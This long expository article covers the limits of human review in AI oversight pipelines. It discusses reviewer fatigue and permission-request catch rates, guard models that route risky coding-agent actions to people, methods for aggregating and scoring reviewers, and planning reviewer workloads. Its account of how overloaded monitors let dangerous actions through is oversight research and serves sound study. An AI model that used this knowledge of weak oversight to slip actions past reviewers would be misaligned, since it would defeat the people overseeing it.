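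The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which should have made them more careful, but they were in a test environment with none of their own projects at risk. Anthropic also had a product decision to justify, because it was replacing these requests with an automated check by default. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared, so people who had already seen 50 requests may have differed from the rest, for example by clicking faster.

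Even if the drop from 17% to 5% is real, fatigue is only one possible cause. The testers had also seen a long series of harmless requests, so they could have become habituated within a single session and learned that danger was rare. A break would address the fatigue, but asking for permission less often, and only for commands with some real chance of doing harm, could reduce all three problems.

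### Deciding when to use a tired reviewer

If attention declines predictably, a pipeline can account for it. In learning to defer, a system learns which cases to settle itself and which to pass to a person. Most versions assume that the person is equally accurate all day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption and cites the case of a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when a typical workload was 50.

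Their method, FALCON, uses a curve for the person's accuracy w after n cases. Accuracy starts at $w_0$, rises during a warm-up to a peak after $n_{\text{peak}}$ cases, then declines along an S-shaped curve towards a minimum:

$$w(n) = \begin{cases} w_0 + (w_{\text{peak}} - w_0)\left(\dfrac{n}{n_{\text{peak}}}\right)^2 & \text{up to the peak} \\[2ex] w_{\text{min}} + \dfrac{w_{\text{peak}} - w_{\text{min}}}{1 + e^{k(n - n_{\text{mid}})}} & \text{after it.} \end{cases}$$

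Here $n_{\text{mid}}$ is the midpoint of the decline and k sets its steepness. With one of the paper's example settings and a session of 100 cases, a person's accuracy starts at 80% and peaks at 90% after ten cases. It is still 89% after 40 cases, but falls to 75% after 60 and about 61% after 80.

For each new case, FALCON uses the case and the number of cases the person has already handled to choose whether the AI or the person should answer. Each case the person handles changes how accurate they will be on later ones. FALCON learns by trial and error to get as many right answers as possible over the whole session, within limits on the person's workload. It can therefore learn to reserve the person, while they are fresh, for cases the AI would probably get wrong, and to stop relying on them once they are tired.

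In tests on four sets of images, FALCON was more accurate than earlier methods however the work was divided. It was trained on many different fatigue curves, so it could also handle new ones without fitting a curve to each person. But all of these tests used a simulated person, who gave the right answer with probability w(n) and otherwise a random wrong one. In the simulation, every image was equally difficult, fatigue came only from the cases passed to the person, and recovery between sessions was complete. The tests show that planning around fatigue helps if people tire in this way. *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025) reports fewer labelling errors when a system takes annotators' mood and fatigue into account, but those annotators were simulated too.

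Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, applies the same idea to coding agents. A guard program gives each proposed action a risk score, lets the low-scoring actions run, and sends the rest to a human reviewer. Turan assembled 125 actions, many of them deliberately hard to judge, and labelled 83 as too dangerous to run without approval. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity of C reviews. After that, reliability falls by 0.02 with each further review until it reaches a floor of 0.2. After ℓ reviews it is

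$$r(\ell) = \max\{0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\,\max(0,\,\ell - C)\}.$$

With C = 25, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 reviews, deteriorates over the next 40 and then catches only one dangerous action in five. If all 125 actions go to the reviewer, the last 60 are reviewed at this lowest level of reliability. If the dangerous actions were spread evenly through the queue, the reviewer would miss about 52% of them. In Turan's simulation the reviewer missed 57%, presumably because more of them came late.

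If the guard sends only the riskiest 64%, or 80 actions, 15 arrive after the reviewer's reliability has reached its minimum. If the dangerous actions are spread evenly among the 80, the reviewer would miss about 36% of them. Some dangerous actions run without review, but the total share that gets through is still lower, at 42%. The table shows the results for three capacities.

| Capacity C | Best share to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if all are sent |
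|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

This result follows from the assumed curve. If the reviewer's reliability stayed constant, sending them an extra action could only increase the number of dangerous actions caught. Turan did not fit the curve to data from people and describes a human study as the obvious next step. The curve also overstates reliability at the start, since even fresh reviewers make mistakes.

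Turan's curve may overestimate how many dangerous actions reviewers catch, at least for permission requests. Under the curve, five fresh reviewers with 25 actions each would catch every dangerous one. But Anthropic's testers caught about 17% even early in a session, and reviewers like them would miss most of the dangerous actions however the work was divided.

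## Measuring what one reviewer can verify

A pipeline can rest a tired reviewer or save hard cases for an expert only if it measures how well each of them is checking. Possible measures include reviewers' stated confidence, the time they spend, how often their verdicts match other people's, and how they perform on outputs with known faults. Only the last measures detection directly, and it takes the most resources.

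### Stated confidence and time spent

Asking reviewers how confident they are takes little effort, and in Carro and colleagues' debate experiments the more confident verdicts were more often right. But confidence is a poor way to compare people, because one reviewer may say 80% where an equally accurate reviewer says 60%. Help from an AI model can also distort confidence, and in Bowman and colleagues' experiment it pushed people's confidence above their accuracy. Self-declared expertise was no better a guide in Hartmann's study, where people who called themselves linguists did no better than everyone else.

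Sometimes a reviewer has a useful doubt that the form has no place to record. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience rated educational videos. One video on cell division put DNA replication in the wrong phase. All 12 accepted the explanation as essentially correct, although one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. Anyone who looked only at the scores would have given that person's acceptance the same weight as the others'.

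Time spent can show that a check was too short, but not that it was good. Someone who approves a 5,000-word report after 20 seconds has not read it, but someone who takes 20 minutes may read it closely and still miss the fault. Wen and colleagues' reviewers used their full three minutes and missed more errors than before. Longer and harder outputs also take more time to check, so a pipeline would have to compare reviewers on similar work. Researchers often cannot make that comparison with RLHF preference data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) point out in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that time on task, breaks and workload are usually missing from the data available for analysis.

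### Why reviewers disagree

Comparing verdicts is the most common check on reviewers, since it needs no answer key. In the three early RLHF projects that Freedman and colleagues list, annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time. What this implies about accuracy depends on why they disagreed. If both groups were equally accurate and erred independently, they were right about 87% of the time at 23% disagreement and 75% at 37%. If the researchers were always right, the annotators were right 77% to 63% of the time. If the answers differed only in style, perhaps nobody made a mistake.

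The source of disagreement between reviewers that matters for verification capacity is plain error. One reviewer missed a fault that the other saw, and would probably change their verdict if shown it.

Ambiguous items divide even careful people. To test this, Nakamura and colleagues compared the language models' labels with those of each of their three doctoral students in turn. In the seven studies where the students agreed most, the models matched a student on 89% of texts when the other two students agreed with each other, but on only 66% when those two disagreed. Crowd workers also disagreed more on texts that had divided the students. Disagreement therefore depended heavily on the text, regardless of the reader. Difficult texts with definite answers could produce the same pattern, so better evidence for ambiguity is that agreement rose sharply after the team rewrote one study's vague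 rules.

Reviewers with different values can agree on every fact and still reach different verdicts. If one person thinks a joke about a politician is harmless and another finds it offensive, showing them more evidence won't help. Reviewers can also disagree because they read the question differently, and the remedy then is a clearer question. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive.

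People also disagree with themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues searched two preference datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, for cases where the same person had rated nearly the same thing twice. In PRISM, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of 683 pairs. One rater gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, people rate how harmful requests are, and three pairs of requests have the same meaning in different words. On these, 29% of raters' paired scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person scored two requests for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0.

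Inconsistent raters are hard to screen out. The inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks, and demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of it. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters also judged requests to be less harmful, by 13 points on average, so their errors did not cancel out. Part of that gap may arise because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Excluding the most inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests, though some of those verdicts would have changed anyway, because removing raters at random also flips some close votes.

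A reviewer's temporary state may affect their judgments, but researchers have barely tested this. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that stressful work could change what raters reward, perhaps towards more emotional or validating answers. Suppose raters normally prefer a blunt, accurate answer to a soothing, vague one 70% of the time, but only 40% of the time after hours of reading distressing material. If a third of the labels come from raters who have just done those hours, the pooled preference is 60%, and if two thirds do, it is 50%. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would measure the 50% more precisely but would not recover the 70%. The hypothesis is plausible, but most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, and there is little about people who rank chatbot answers.

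Giving a reviewer the same item again a week later takes little effort and can reveal answers that depended on the reviewer's state at the time or had no opinion behind them, but it misses mistakes the reviewer makes every time.

### Scoring people by agreement

Ranking reviewers by how often they agree with the majority can put the best one last. Suppose five people check 100 outputs, ten of which contain a fault that only one reviewer has the training to see. Everyone is right about the other 90. The specialist is then right about all 100 outputs but agrees with the majority on only 90, while the other four are right about 90 and agree with the majority on all 100. A pipeline that pays for agreement or drops the lowest scorer would favor the four reviewers who missed the faults over the one who caught them.

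The cell-division video is a real case. Any thirteenth expert who had caught the error would have looked like an outlier.

Raw agreement also depends on how varied the verdicts are. Krippendorff's alpha, which Nakamura and colleagues use, corrects for this by dividing the observed disagreement by the amount expected from chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}.$$

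Three students agreed 90% of the time on whether a text concerned commercial issues and 86% of the time on whether it concerned finance. But few texts concerned commercial issues, so chance alone would have produced about 84% agreement there, compared with about 61% for finance. Alpha, which corrects for chance, was therefore lower for commercial issues (0.37) than for finance (0.64). It doesn't correct for shared mistakes, so five reviewers who all miss the same errors can still have an alpha of 1.

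### Estimating error rates without an answer key

A more careful way to learn from agreement gives some reviewers' verdicts more weight than others'. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed it in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* for patient records, where nobody may know the true answer to a question. Their model assigns each reviewer a confusion matrix, a table of how often that person gives each verdict for each true state of the output. With only two verdicts, the matrix is fully described by the detection rate D and the false-alarm rate F.

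If these rates were known, working out whether an output is faulty would be easy. If it were known which outputs are faulty, working out the rates would be easy. Dawid and Skene's procedure starts with neither and alternates between them:

1. Guess which outputs are faulty, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true and calculate each reviewer's D and F.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the chance that each output is faulty.
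4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, counting each output as partly faulty and partly sound according to its chance, until the numbers stop changing.

With p as the share of faulty outputs, step 3 uses this formula for the odds that an output is faulty:

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\;\times\prod_{\text{rejecting reviewers}}\frac{D_r}{F_r}\;\times\prod_{\text{approving reviewers}}\frac{1-D_r}{1-F_r}.$$

In this example, three reviewers, A, B and C, each check the same 12 outputs. The last column of the table shows the result of one pass.

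| Number of outputs | A | B | C | Majority vote | Chance of being faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | reject | reject | reject | faulty | 91% |
| 2 | approve | reject | reject | faulty | 78% |
| 2 | reject | approve | reject | faulty | 78% |
| 2 | reject | approve | approve | sound | 14% |
| 2 | approve | reject | approve | sound | 14% |
| 1 | approve | approve | reject | sound | 56% |
| 1 | approve | approve | approve | sound | 6% |

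The majority calls six outputs faulty and six sound. A and B each reject four of the six "faulty" outputs and two of the six "sound" ones. C rejects all six "faulty" outputs and one "sound" one. Counts this small can produce rates of exactly 0% or 100%, so a common correction is to add one imaginary rejection and one imaginary approval to each group. That gives A and B each a detection rate of 5/8 and a false-alarm rate of 3/8, and C rates of 7/8 and 2/8.

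On the output that only C rejects, each approval from A or B multiplies the odds that the output is faulty by (3/8)/(5/8), or 0.6, and C's rejection multiplies them by (7/8)/(2/8), or 3.5. The odds become 0.6 × 0.6 × 3.5 = 1.26, a 56% chance. C's single vote now outweighs the other two, and a second pass raises the chance to 59%. The method can favor a dissenter who is right, if that dissenter has built a good record by agreeing with the majority on other outputs. Twelve outputs are far too few to rely on in practice.

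A few gold labels give the loop a better start than a majority vote. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applies the method to two language models that classified programmers' comments, and sets the initial rates from 400 human labels. Starting information of this kind is essential with only two labellers, because a disagreement between them does not show which one is wrong.

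### When reviewers make the same mistakes

*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states the two assumptions behind Dawid and Skene's model: each reviewer behaves the same way throughout, and different reviewers' errors are independent given the true answer. Fatigue and habituation undermine the first assumption, but the consequences are worse when reviewers share a blind spot, which breaks the second.

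Suppose the same three reviewers check another 12 outputs. Four have obvious faults, and everyone rejects them. Five are sound, and everyone approves them. The other three have a subtle fault that only C catches, so C is right every time and A and B miss three of the seven faults. The majority vote marks these three outputs as sound, so the next step counts C's correct rejections as false alarms. With the same small correction, it gives A and B a false-alarm rate of 10% and C one of 40%. Because A and B's shared mistake has made them look more reliable than C, the estimated chance that the three outputs are faulty is only about 3%, and further passes leave it near 5%.

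Knowing each person's true error rates would not fully solve the problem. Suppose a reviewer rejects 90% of faulty outputs and 10% of sound ones, and half of all outputs are faulty. After one rejection, the chance of a fault is 90%. If a second reviewer always copies the first, the chance is still 90%, but the formula assumes the two are independent, so it multiplies the odds by nine again and gives 98.8%. Five copies would raise its estimate above 99.99%. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) describes a case with three annotators in which assuming independence leads to near-certainty in the wrong answer, even though every individual error rate is correct.

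Their alternative adds a term for each pair of reviewers. If v is 1 for a rejection and 0 for an approval, the probability of a set of verdicts on an output whose true state is y is proportional to

$$\exp\Big(\sum_j h_j^{(y)} v_j + \sum_{j<k} W_{jk}^{(y)} v_j v_k\Big).$$

The h terms describe how readily each reviewer rejects, and W is positive for two reviewers who tend to reject the same outputs. If W is the same for faulty and sound outputs, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights that allow for the overlap. If W differs, the pattern of agreement is also evidence of whether an output is faulty. In an extreme case that the paper analyses, every reviewer rejects half of the faulty outputs and half of the sound ones, so a single reviewer's vote is uninformative, but the reviewers nearly all vote the same way on one kind of output and agree much less on the other. A method that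 assumes independence can't distinguish the two kinds however many reviewers there are, while one that measures how much they agree becomes almost perfect as their number grows.

A simpler calculation shows how much evidence a panel provides. If n reviewers' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel's average error rate varies as much as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

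independent reviewers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured ρ for ten AI judges and found 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5. Three stronger models from different companies were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three worth about 1.4. These figures describe AI judges, and human panels may have more varied errors, as the chemists in *ChemExplain* did. Anyone who wants the figure for a human panel needs some gold labels, because measuring correlated errors requires knowing which verdicts were errors.

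The average correlation can also be misleading. When Hossain and colleagues concentrated the errors in a small group of judges, the average could fall while the majority vote became less reliable.

### Allowing for difficulty

The basic Dawid–Skene model ignores how hard each output is. A reviewer who happens to get the difficult ones will look worse than a colleague with easy ones. GLAD, which Whitehill and colleagues introduced in 2009, gives each person an ability α and each item an easiness β, and sets the chance of a correct label at

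$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha\beta}}.$$

Under GLAD, someone with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time when β is 1 and 55% of the time when it is 0.1. Like Dawid and Skene's method, GLAD estimates everything from the labels alone. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) notes that GLAD needs fewer parameters but assumes symmetric errors, so it cannot distinguish a reviewer who misses faults from one who raises false alarms. GLAD also cannot represent a deceptive fault that most competent reviewers approve, because the accuracy of a person with positive ability falls towards 50% as an item gets harder, but never below it.

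Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, usually starts from a known answer key. In its common two-parameter form, a person with ability θ answers an item correctly with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}.$$

Here b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger people from weaker ones. Suppose one reviewer judges 90% of an easy set of outputs correctly and another judges 70% of a harder set correctly. If a is 1 and the harder set is two units more difficult, the second reviewer is better. The second would get about 95% of the easy set right, and the first would get about 55% of the harder set right. The pipeline can place the two sets on the same scale only if they share some outputs or reviewers.

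A single ability score would still hide the difference between a chemist's ability in their own domain and in the rest of chemistry. For language models, *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) estimates a separate ability for each type of question and pulls each estimate towards the model's overall ability, so that a handful of answers cannot move it far. A pipeline could estimate its reviewers' abilities in the same way when it has only a few tests per person for each kind of output.

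For comparisons between two answers, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, adapt the Elo ratings used in chess. In the public "arenas" that rank chatbots, people see two models' answers and vote for one. If models i and j have ratings R, annotator k prefers model i with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta_k(R_i-R_j)}}.$$

This resembles the usual model of RLHF comparisons, except that each person has their own θ. Someone with a θ of zero votes at random, and someone with a negative θ tends to prefer the weaker model. The method fits the ratings and the θs together. Reversing every sign would fit the votes equally well, so Liu and colleagues require the θs to have a positive sum because they assume most people vote responsibly.

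In a test on 4,321 votes by 42 people, each of whom had cast at least 50, am-ELO predicted held-out votes only slightly better than a version with one shared θ. It scored 0.758 rather than 0.750, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It was much better at detecting sabotage. When the researchers replaced some people's votes with ties, random choices or reversed preferences, am-ELO identified those people with an F1 score of up to 95 out of 100.

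Real reviewers with limited capacity don't behave like saboteurs, though. Liu and colleagues show that people with a higher θ vote more consistently with the overall ranking. A person can have a low θ because they read carelessly, have unusual tastes, or know a subject that the popular model gets wrong. We can't tell these causes apart from the fitted θ, so it would be risky to exclude people on that basis alone.

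### Tests with known answers

Gold-label items avoid the dependence on majority opinion. The pipeline mixes outputs with known verdicts into a reviewer's ordinary work and counts how many the reviewer gets right. This count is only as reliable as the labels. In a benchmark for judging AI answers, Land and Bikel found an item whose preferred answer claimed that women are expected to take the lead in Japanese business meetings, so a reviewer who rejected that answer would have been marked wrong.

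Item response theory can help find items with wrong answer keys. If stronger respondents are less likely than weaker ones to give an item's official answer, that answer is suspect. Land and Bikel applied this test to 114 models' answers on seven benchmarks. A language model judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious items to be mislabelled, but it relied on several strong models' opinions, so disagreement among strong models served both to flag an item and to confirm the mistake. The same approach could check gold items for human reviewers, but only if many people had answered each one.

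Gold items labelled by experts have a further bias. They include only faults that the experts found, so no reviewer's score reflects the faults that experts miss.

Seeded errors reduce that problem, because whoever plants an error knows where it is. They also help identify lucky rejections, since the reviewer can be asked to point to the error. But planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. For example, a deleted line that crashes the program is a poor substitute for a subtle flaw in its logic.

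In their teaching-video study, Dong and colleagues planted errors in an AI system's ratings of the videos. Twelve experts first scored each of 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, said how much they agreed with each score, and could revise their own. They knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that the researchers had changed some of its scores by two points or more. The analysis uses 26 of these altered scores.

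If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 out of 5 counts as a catch, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the AI's correct scores. That gives a d′ of about 1.1, between the values for the two reviewers in the earlier example. The experts caught 51% of the scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh. Detection rose from 29% for errors of two points to 55% for errors of four. The team had dropped planted errors that experts could not check from the video or did not clearly agree on, so detection of ordinary AI errors could well be lower.

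The experts often recognized a bad score without changing their own rating. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that recognizing a problem and revising a rating are separate. An expert who has already given a sound score has no reason to change it after seeing a bad one, so the low revision rate is not necessarily a failure. But it means that final ratings and revisions alone would show very little about which AI errors the experts had noticed, so the pipeline has to collect their verdicts on the AI's output directly.

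### What a precise estimate costs

If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 seeded errors, the best estimate of their detection rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 48% to 85%. The reviewer may miss anywhere from about half of all errors to one in seven. If a colleague catches 10 of 20, the difference could easily be chance.

That uncertainty carries over into any estimate of what the reviewer has missed in real work. If the reviewer found 35 natural faults last month, a detection rate of 70% implies that there were 50 in total and that the reviewer missed 15. Across the interval, the number missed could be anywhere from 6 to 38. These estimates assume that natural faults are as easy to spot as planted ones.

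Precision improves slowly as the number of seeded errors grows. With 80 seeded errors and the same 70% score, the interval is about 59% to 79%, and narrowing it to five points either side takes around 320 seeded errors. Each result also covers only one reviewer and one kind of output. If each check takes 15 minutes, even a test with 20 seeded errors takes five hours, so at that rate testing 30 reviewers on five kinds of output takes 750 hours. Measuring false alarms also requires outputs known to be sound.

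Models that share information across people and tasks can reduce the amount of testing each reviewer needs, but they require further assumptions. Assigning work may also need only a rough estimate, and twenty seeded errors are enough to tell a reviewer who catches 90% of faults from one who catches 30%.

### Modelling what the reviewer believes

Every method so far tries to measure how often a reviewer is wrong. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose finding out what the reviewer thought they were looking at, so that a model can still learn from a mistaken verdict. They start from an early experiment in which people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes praised the hand for grasping the ball when it was only in front of it. Ordinary training would reward the hand for being in front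 of the ball. If the developers knew that the evaluator believed the hand was holding the ball, they could credit the praise to grasping instead.

In Lang and Forré's model, an output o has features f, such as validity or a security vulnerability, and the reviewer places a value R on each. λ is how much of a feature the output really has, and ε is how much the reviewer believes it has. Then

$$\text{score given} = \sum_f \epsilon_f(o)\,R_f, \qquad \text{true worth} = \sum_f \lambda_f(o)\,R_f.$$

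The developers want to learn the reviewer's values R, and the reviewer's mistakes are all in ε. In a simplified version of one of the paper's examples, a reviewer scores two working programs that both contain a vulnerability. The reviewer overlooks the vulnerability in the first program and scores it 4, but notices it in the second and scores that one −1. If the developers know what the reviewer noticed, they can infer that working code is worth 4 to this person and a vulnerability −5. The first program is therefore worth −1 by the reviewer's own values, and training should discourage it despite its score of 4.

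The method fails if the reviewer never notices a vulnerability. The scores would then fit a value of −5 or +5 equally well, and training could reward vulnerabilities. Lang and Forré call this remaining uncertainty ambiguity. They prove that it disappears if the reviewer's beliefs about the outputs they have seen cover, in a mathematical sense, all the combinations of features that can occur. In this example, noticing a vulnerability in one program is enough, even if the reviewer overlooks others.

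It is hard to know what a reviewer believes. Lang and Forré show that a more flexible model can replace an exact model of the reviewer if it can represent the same values and beliefs and leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model adapted to mimic reviewers' beliefs. This is a preliminary proposal in a theoretical paper, and it would need testing on people whose beliefs researchers had recorded.

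The approach also requires knowing λ, the features that the output actually has. To correct the score of 4, the developers or their AI model must already know that the first program contains a vulnerability, so the reviewer only judges how bad it is. This makes sense for training, where the aim is to learn what people value, but it is much less useful in deployment, where the reviewer's job is usually to find out whether the program has a vulnerability.

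## Assigning outputs to reviewers with limited capacity

Suppose reviewer A catches 90% of the faults in code and 80% of those in medical answers, while reviewer B catches 80% and 30% respectively. One batch of code and one of medical answers arrive, with five faults in each, and each reviewer has time for one batch. The three ways of assigning the batches give these average results.

| Assignment | Code faults caught | Medical faults caught | Total out of 10 |
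|---|---|---|---|
| A takes medical, B takes code | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| At random | 4.25 | 2.75 | 7 |
| A takes code, B takes medical | 4.5 | 1.5 | 6 |

Giving A the code is the worst choice, even though A is better than B at both kinds of work and does best on code. A leads B by 10 percentage points on code and by 50 on medical answers, so assigning A to the medical batch improves accuracy five times as much. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026) prove this as a general rule for two reviewers in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*. The pipeline should rank outputs by how far the first reviewer's accuracy exceeds the second's, then assign them to the first reviewer, starting at the top, until that reviewer's time runs out.

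The estimates behind this choice can be rough. If the other three rates are right, giving A the medical batch is best unless B's true rate on code is below 40%, half the estimated 80%. Even with all four rates uncertain, testing each reviewer on ten seeded errors of each kind would lead to the wrong choice only about 5% of the time, and using twenty of each kind would cut that to about 1%.

The assignment also depends on the number of faults and the harm they do. Reviewer A should switch to code if the code batch contains more than five times as many faults as the medical batch, or if each code fault does more than five times as much harm.

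### Planning a whole batch

Most pipelines have more than two reviewers and outputs that don't fall neatly into two kinds. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a method for larger teams. It learns from past cases, each recorded with its details, the correct answer, one reviewer's decision and that reviewer's name. Earlier methods for teams generally assumed that every reviewer had judged every recorded case, which few businesses could arrange.

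DeCCaF trains two models on the record. The first classifies cases itself and estimates how likely it is to be right. The second estimates how likely a given reviewer is to be right about a given case. It covers the whole team and takes the reviewer's identity as an input, so it can use colleagues' decisions when it has few from one person. Both models give more weight to cases where a mistake would be more serious.

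A solver then assigns the whole batch, such as a day's work. Let $\hat{P}_{ir}$ be the estimated chance that r, who may be a person or the classifier, is right about case i, and let $x_{ir}$ be 1 if r gets that case and 0 otherwise. The solver tries to

$$\text{maximize}\;\sum_i\sum_r \hat{P}_{ir}\,x_{ir}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i x_{ir}=H_r\;\text{ for each person } r,\qquad\sum_r x_{ir}=1\;\text{ for each case } i.$$

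The first condition gives each person their quota of cases, $H_r$. Without it, the solver would send everything to any reviewer who was better than everyone else at every case. The second condition sends each case to exactly one decision-maker. Quotas aren't used in training, so managers can change them every day as people go on leave or come back. Finding the best assignment can take a very long time, but Alves and colleagues saw no significant improvement after 60 seconds.

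Planning the whole batch at once avoids the poor assignments that can result from handling outputs one at a time. If a pipeline gives each output to the best reviewer who still has time, A will get the code whenever the code arrives first. B then gets the medical batch, and the two reviewers catch only six faults.

### Results with simulated analysts

Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on bank account applications that an automatic system had flagged as possible fraud. In each of six scenarios, nine analysts and a classifier shared the flagged applications about equally. The scenarios differed in how many applications the system flagged and in how much a false alarm cost compared with a missed fraud. The table shows the average cost per 100 flagged applications when a missed fraud costs 1 and a false alarm 0.057.

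| Policy | Fewer applications flagged | More applications flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Reject every flagged application | 4.79 | 5.27 |
| Let the classifier decide everything | 4.58 | 4.01 |
| Assign at random | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Pick the best available reviewer, case by case | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| DeCCaF | 3.4 | 3.19 |

Across the six scenarios, DeCCaF cost between 1% and 19% less than random assignment, though the smallest saving could not be distinguished from chance. Alves and colleagues conclude that modeling the whole team jointly helps. But the case-by-case method, unlike DeCCaF, uses a separate model for each reviewer and doesn't plan the batch as a whole, so comparing the two can't show how much of the gain came from the joint model.

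A lower cost also doesn't prove that the system has learned which analysts are good at which cases. In the two scenarios where false alarms cost the least, DeCCaF was worse than chance at predicting which decisions an analyst would get right. In one of them, its assignments still cost 15% less than random assignment. The saving probably came from choosing the right cases for the classifier, whose accuracy the system could predict.

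The analysts and applications were all simulated, though the applications were modelled on real ones. A formula set each analyst's chance of error from the details of the application and the flagging system's score, so every analyst had stable strengths and weaknesses that depended on information available to DeCCaF. A real analyst's mistakes may depend on poor sleep or on something that isn't in the file. The experiment therefore shows that DeCCaF can exploit predictable differences between reviewers, but not how large or predictable those differences are among real people.

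### When the best reviewers are overloaded

Someone has to choose the quota that limits each reviewer's work. The fatigue-aware method of Zhang and colleagues sets a minimum workload as well as a maximum. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) makes the decision to request review depend on how much work is already waiting. In its model, an AI system answers each query and reports its confidence, and the pipeline either accepts the answer or adds the query to the experts' queue. The pipeline should request review only if the expected cost of a wrong answer exceeds the cost of the review plus the cost of the extra waiting.

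Suppose a wrong answer costs $100, a review costs $10, and each hour that a query spends in the queue costs $1. The experts finish one query every two hours on average. If the queue is empty, a new query will take about two hours, so sending it for review costs $12 in total and is worthwhile if the answer has more than a 12% chance of being wrong. If nine queries are waiting, the new one will take about 20 hours, and the threshold rises to 30%. This example assumes that no more queries arrive, but the full model also counts the delay each review causes for later queries.

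Saketos and colleagues tested the method on medical exam questions and other datasets. On the medical questions, taking the queue into account mattered a great deal when the experts fell behind but made no difference when they kept up. The model assumes that the experts are always right, so it leaves out any decline in their accuracy as work piles up.

The pipeline also has to estimate how reliable the AI system is at each confidence level, using only the answers it sends for review. If the system happens to do well on the first few answers at some level, the pipeline may start accepting all such answers without review, leaving many errors undetected. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by assuming the lowest accuracy that the evidence plausibly allows. The pipeline then sends more answers for review at levels where it has little data, until there is enough evidence to accept answers at those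 levels without review.

### How specialization hides mistakes

Assigning work by ability also makes it harder to compare reviewers. On an even mix of code and medical answers, A would catch 85% of faults and B 55%. Under the best assignment, A catches 80% of the medical faults and B catches 80% of the code faults, so they look equally good. Alves and colleagues warn that a skilled analyst who gets the hardest cases could get poor performance reviews. They suggest occasionally giving everyone random cases, which would allow fair comparisons and provide new data as people's abilities change.

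When one person reviews every output of a certain kind, nobody else can notice what that person misses. Suppose a fifth of medical faults are wrong doses. Reviewer A misses all of these but catches every other medical fault, while reviewer B catches 30% of both types. If A reviews every medical answer, A catches 80% of the faults, but training on A's verdicts would never discourage wrong doses. If B also checked a random tenth of the medical answers, B would catch only 3% of the wrong doses, but out of 1,000 that would be 30 that A had approved, which should be enough to reveal the problem.

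When reviewers see only one kind of output, there is also no evidence of whether they have improved at others. If B never gets medical answers, the estimate for B will stay at 30% even if B has since learned a lot of medicine. Assigning some cases at random helps here too. In the opening example, doing this with a tenth of the work would lower the average number of faults caught only from 8 to 7.9.

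### Learning abilities while assigning work

Testing everyone before assigning any work takes time, and the results go out of date. Wu and colleagues propose learning reviewers' abilities from the work itself. For each new output x, their method estimates every reviewer's chance of being right, subtracts a penalty for recent work, and picks the reviewer r with the highest score:

$$\text{score}_r = \hat{\mu}_r(x) - \eta\,Q_r.$$

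Here $\hat{\mu}_r(x)$ is the estimated accuracy, and $Q_r$ measures how far the reviewer is ahead of their target share of the work. For each new output, the method adds 1 to $Q_r$ if the reviewer gets it, then subtracts their target share whether or not they got it, but never lets $Q_r$ fall below zero. The constant η sets how strictly the method enforces the targets.

Suppose A and B should each do half the work, η is 0.5, and A has just reviewed the first output. $Q_A$ is now 0.5, so A has a penalty of 0.25. If the next output is code, where A's lead is only 0.10, B gets it. If it is a medical answer, where A's lead is 0.50, A gets it despite the penalty. This penalty adjusts to the demand for A's time, but in theory the best policy uses a constant penalty for each reviewer. Any constant penalty for A between 0.10 and 0.50 would give A the medical work and B the code.

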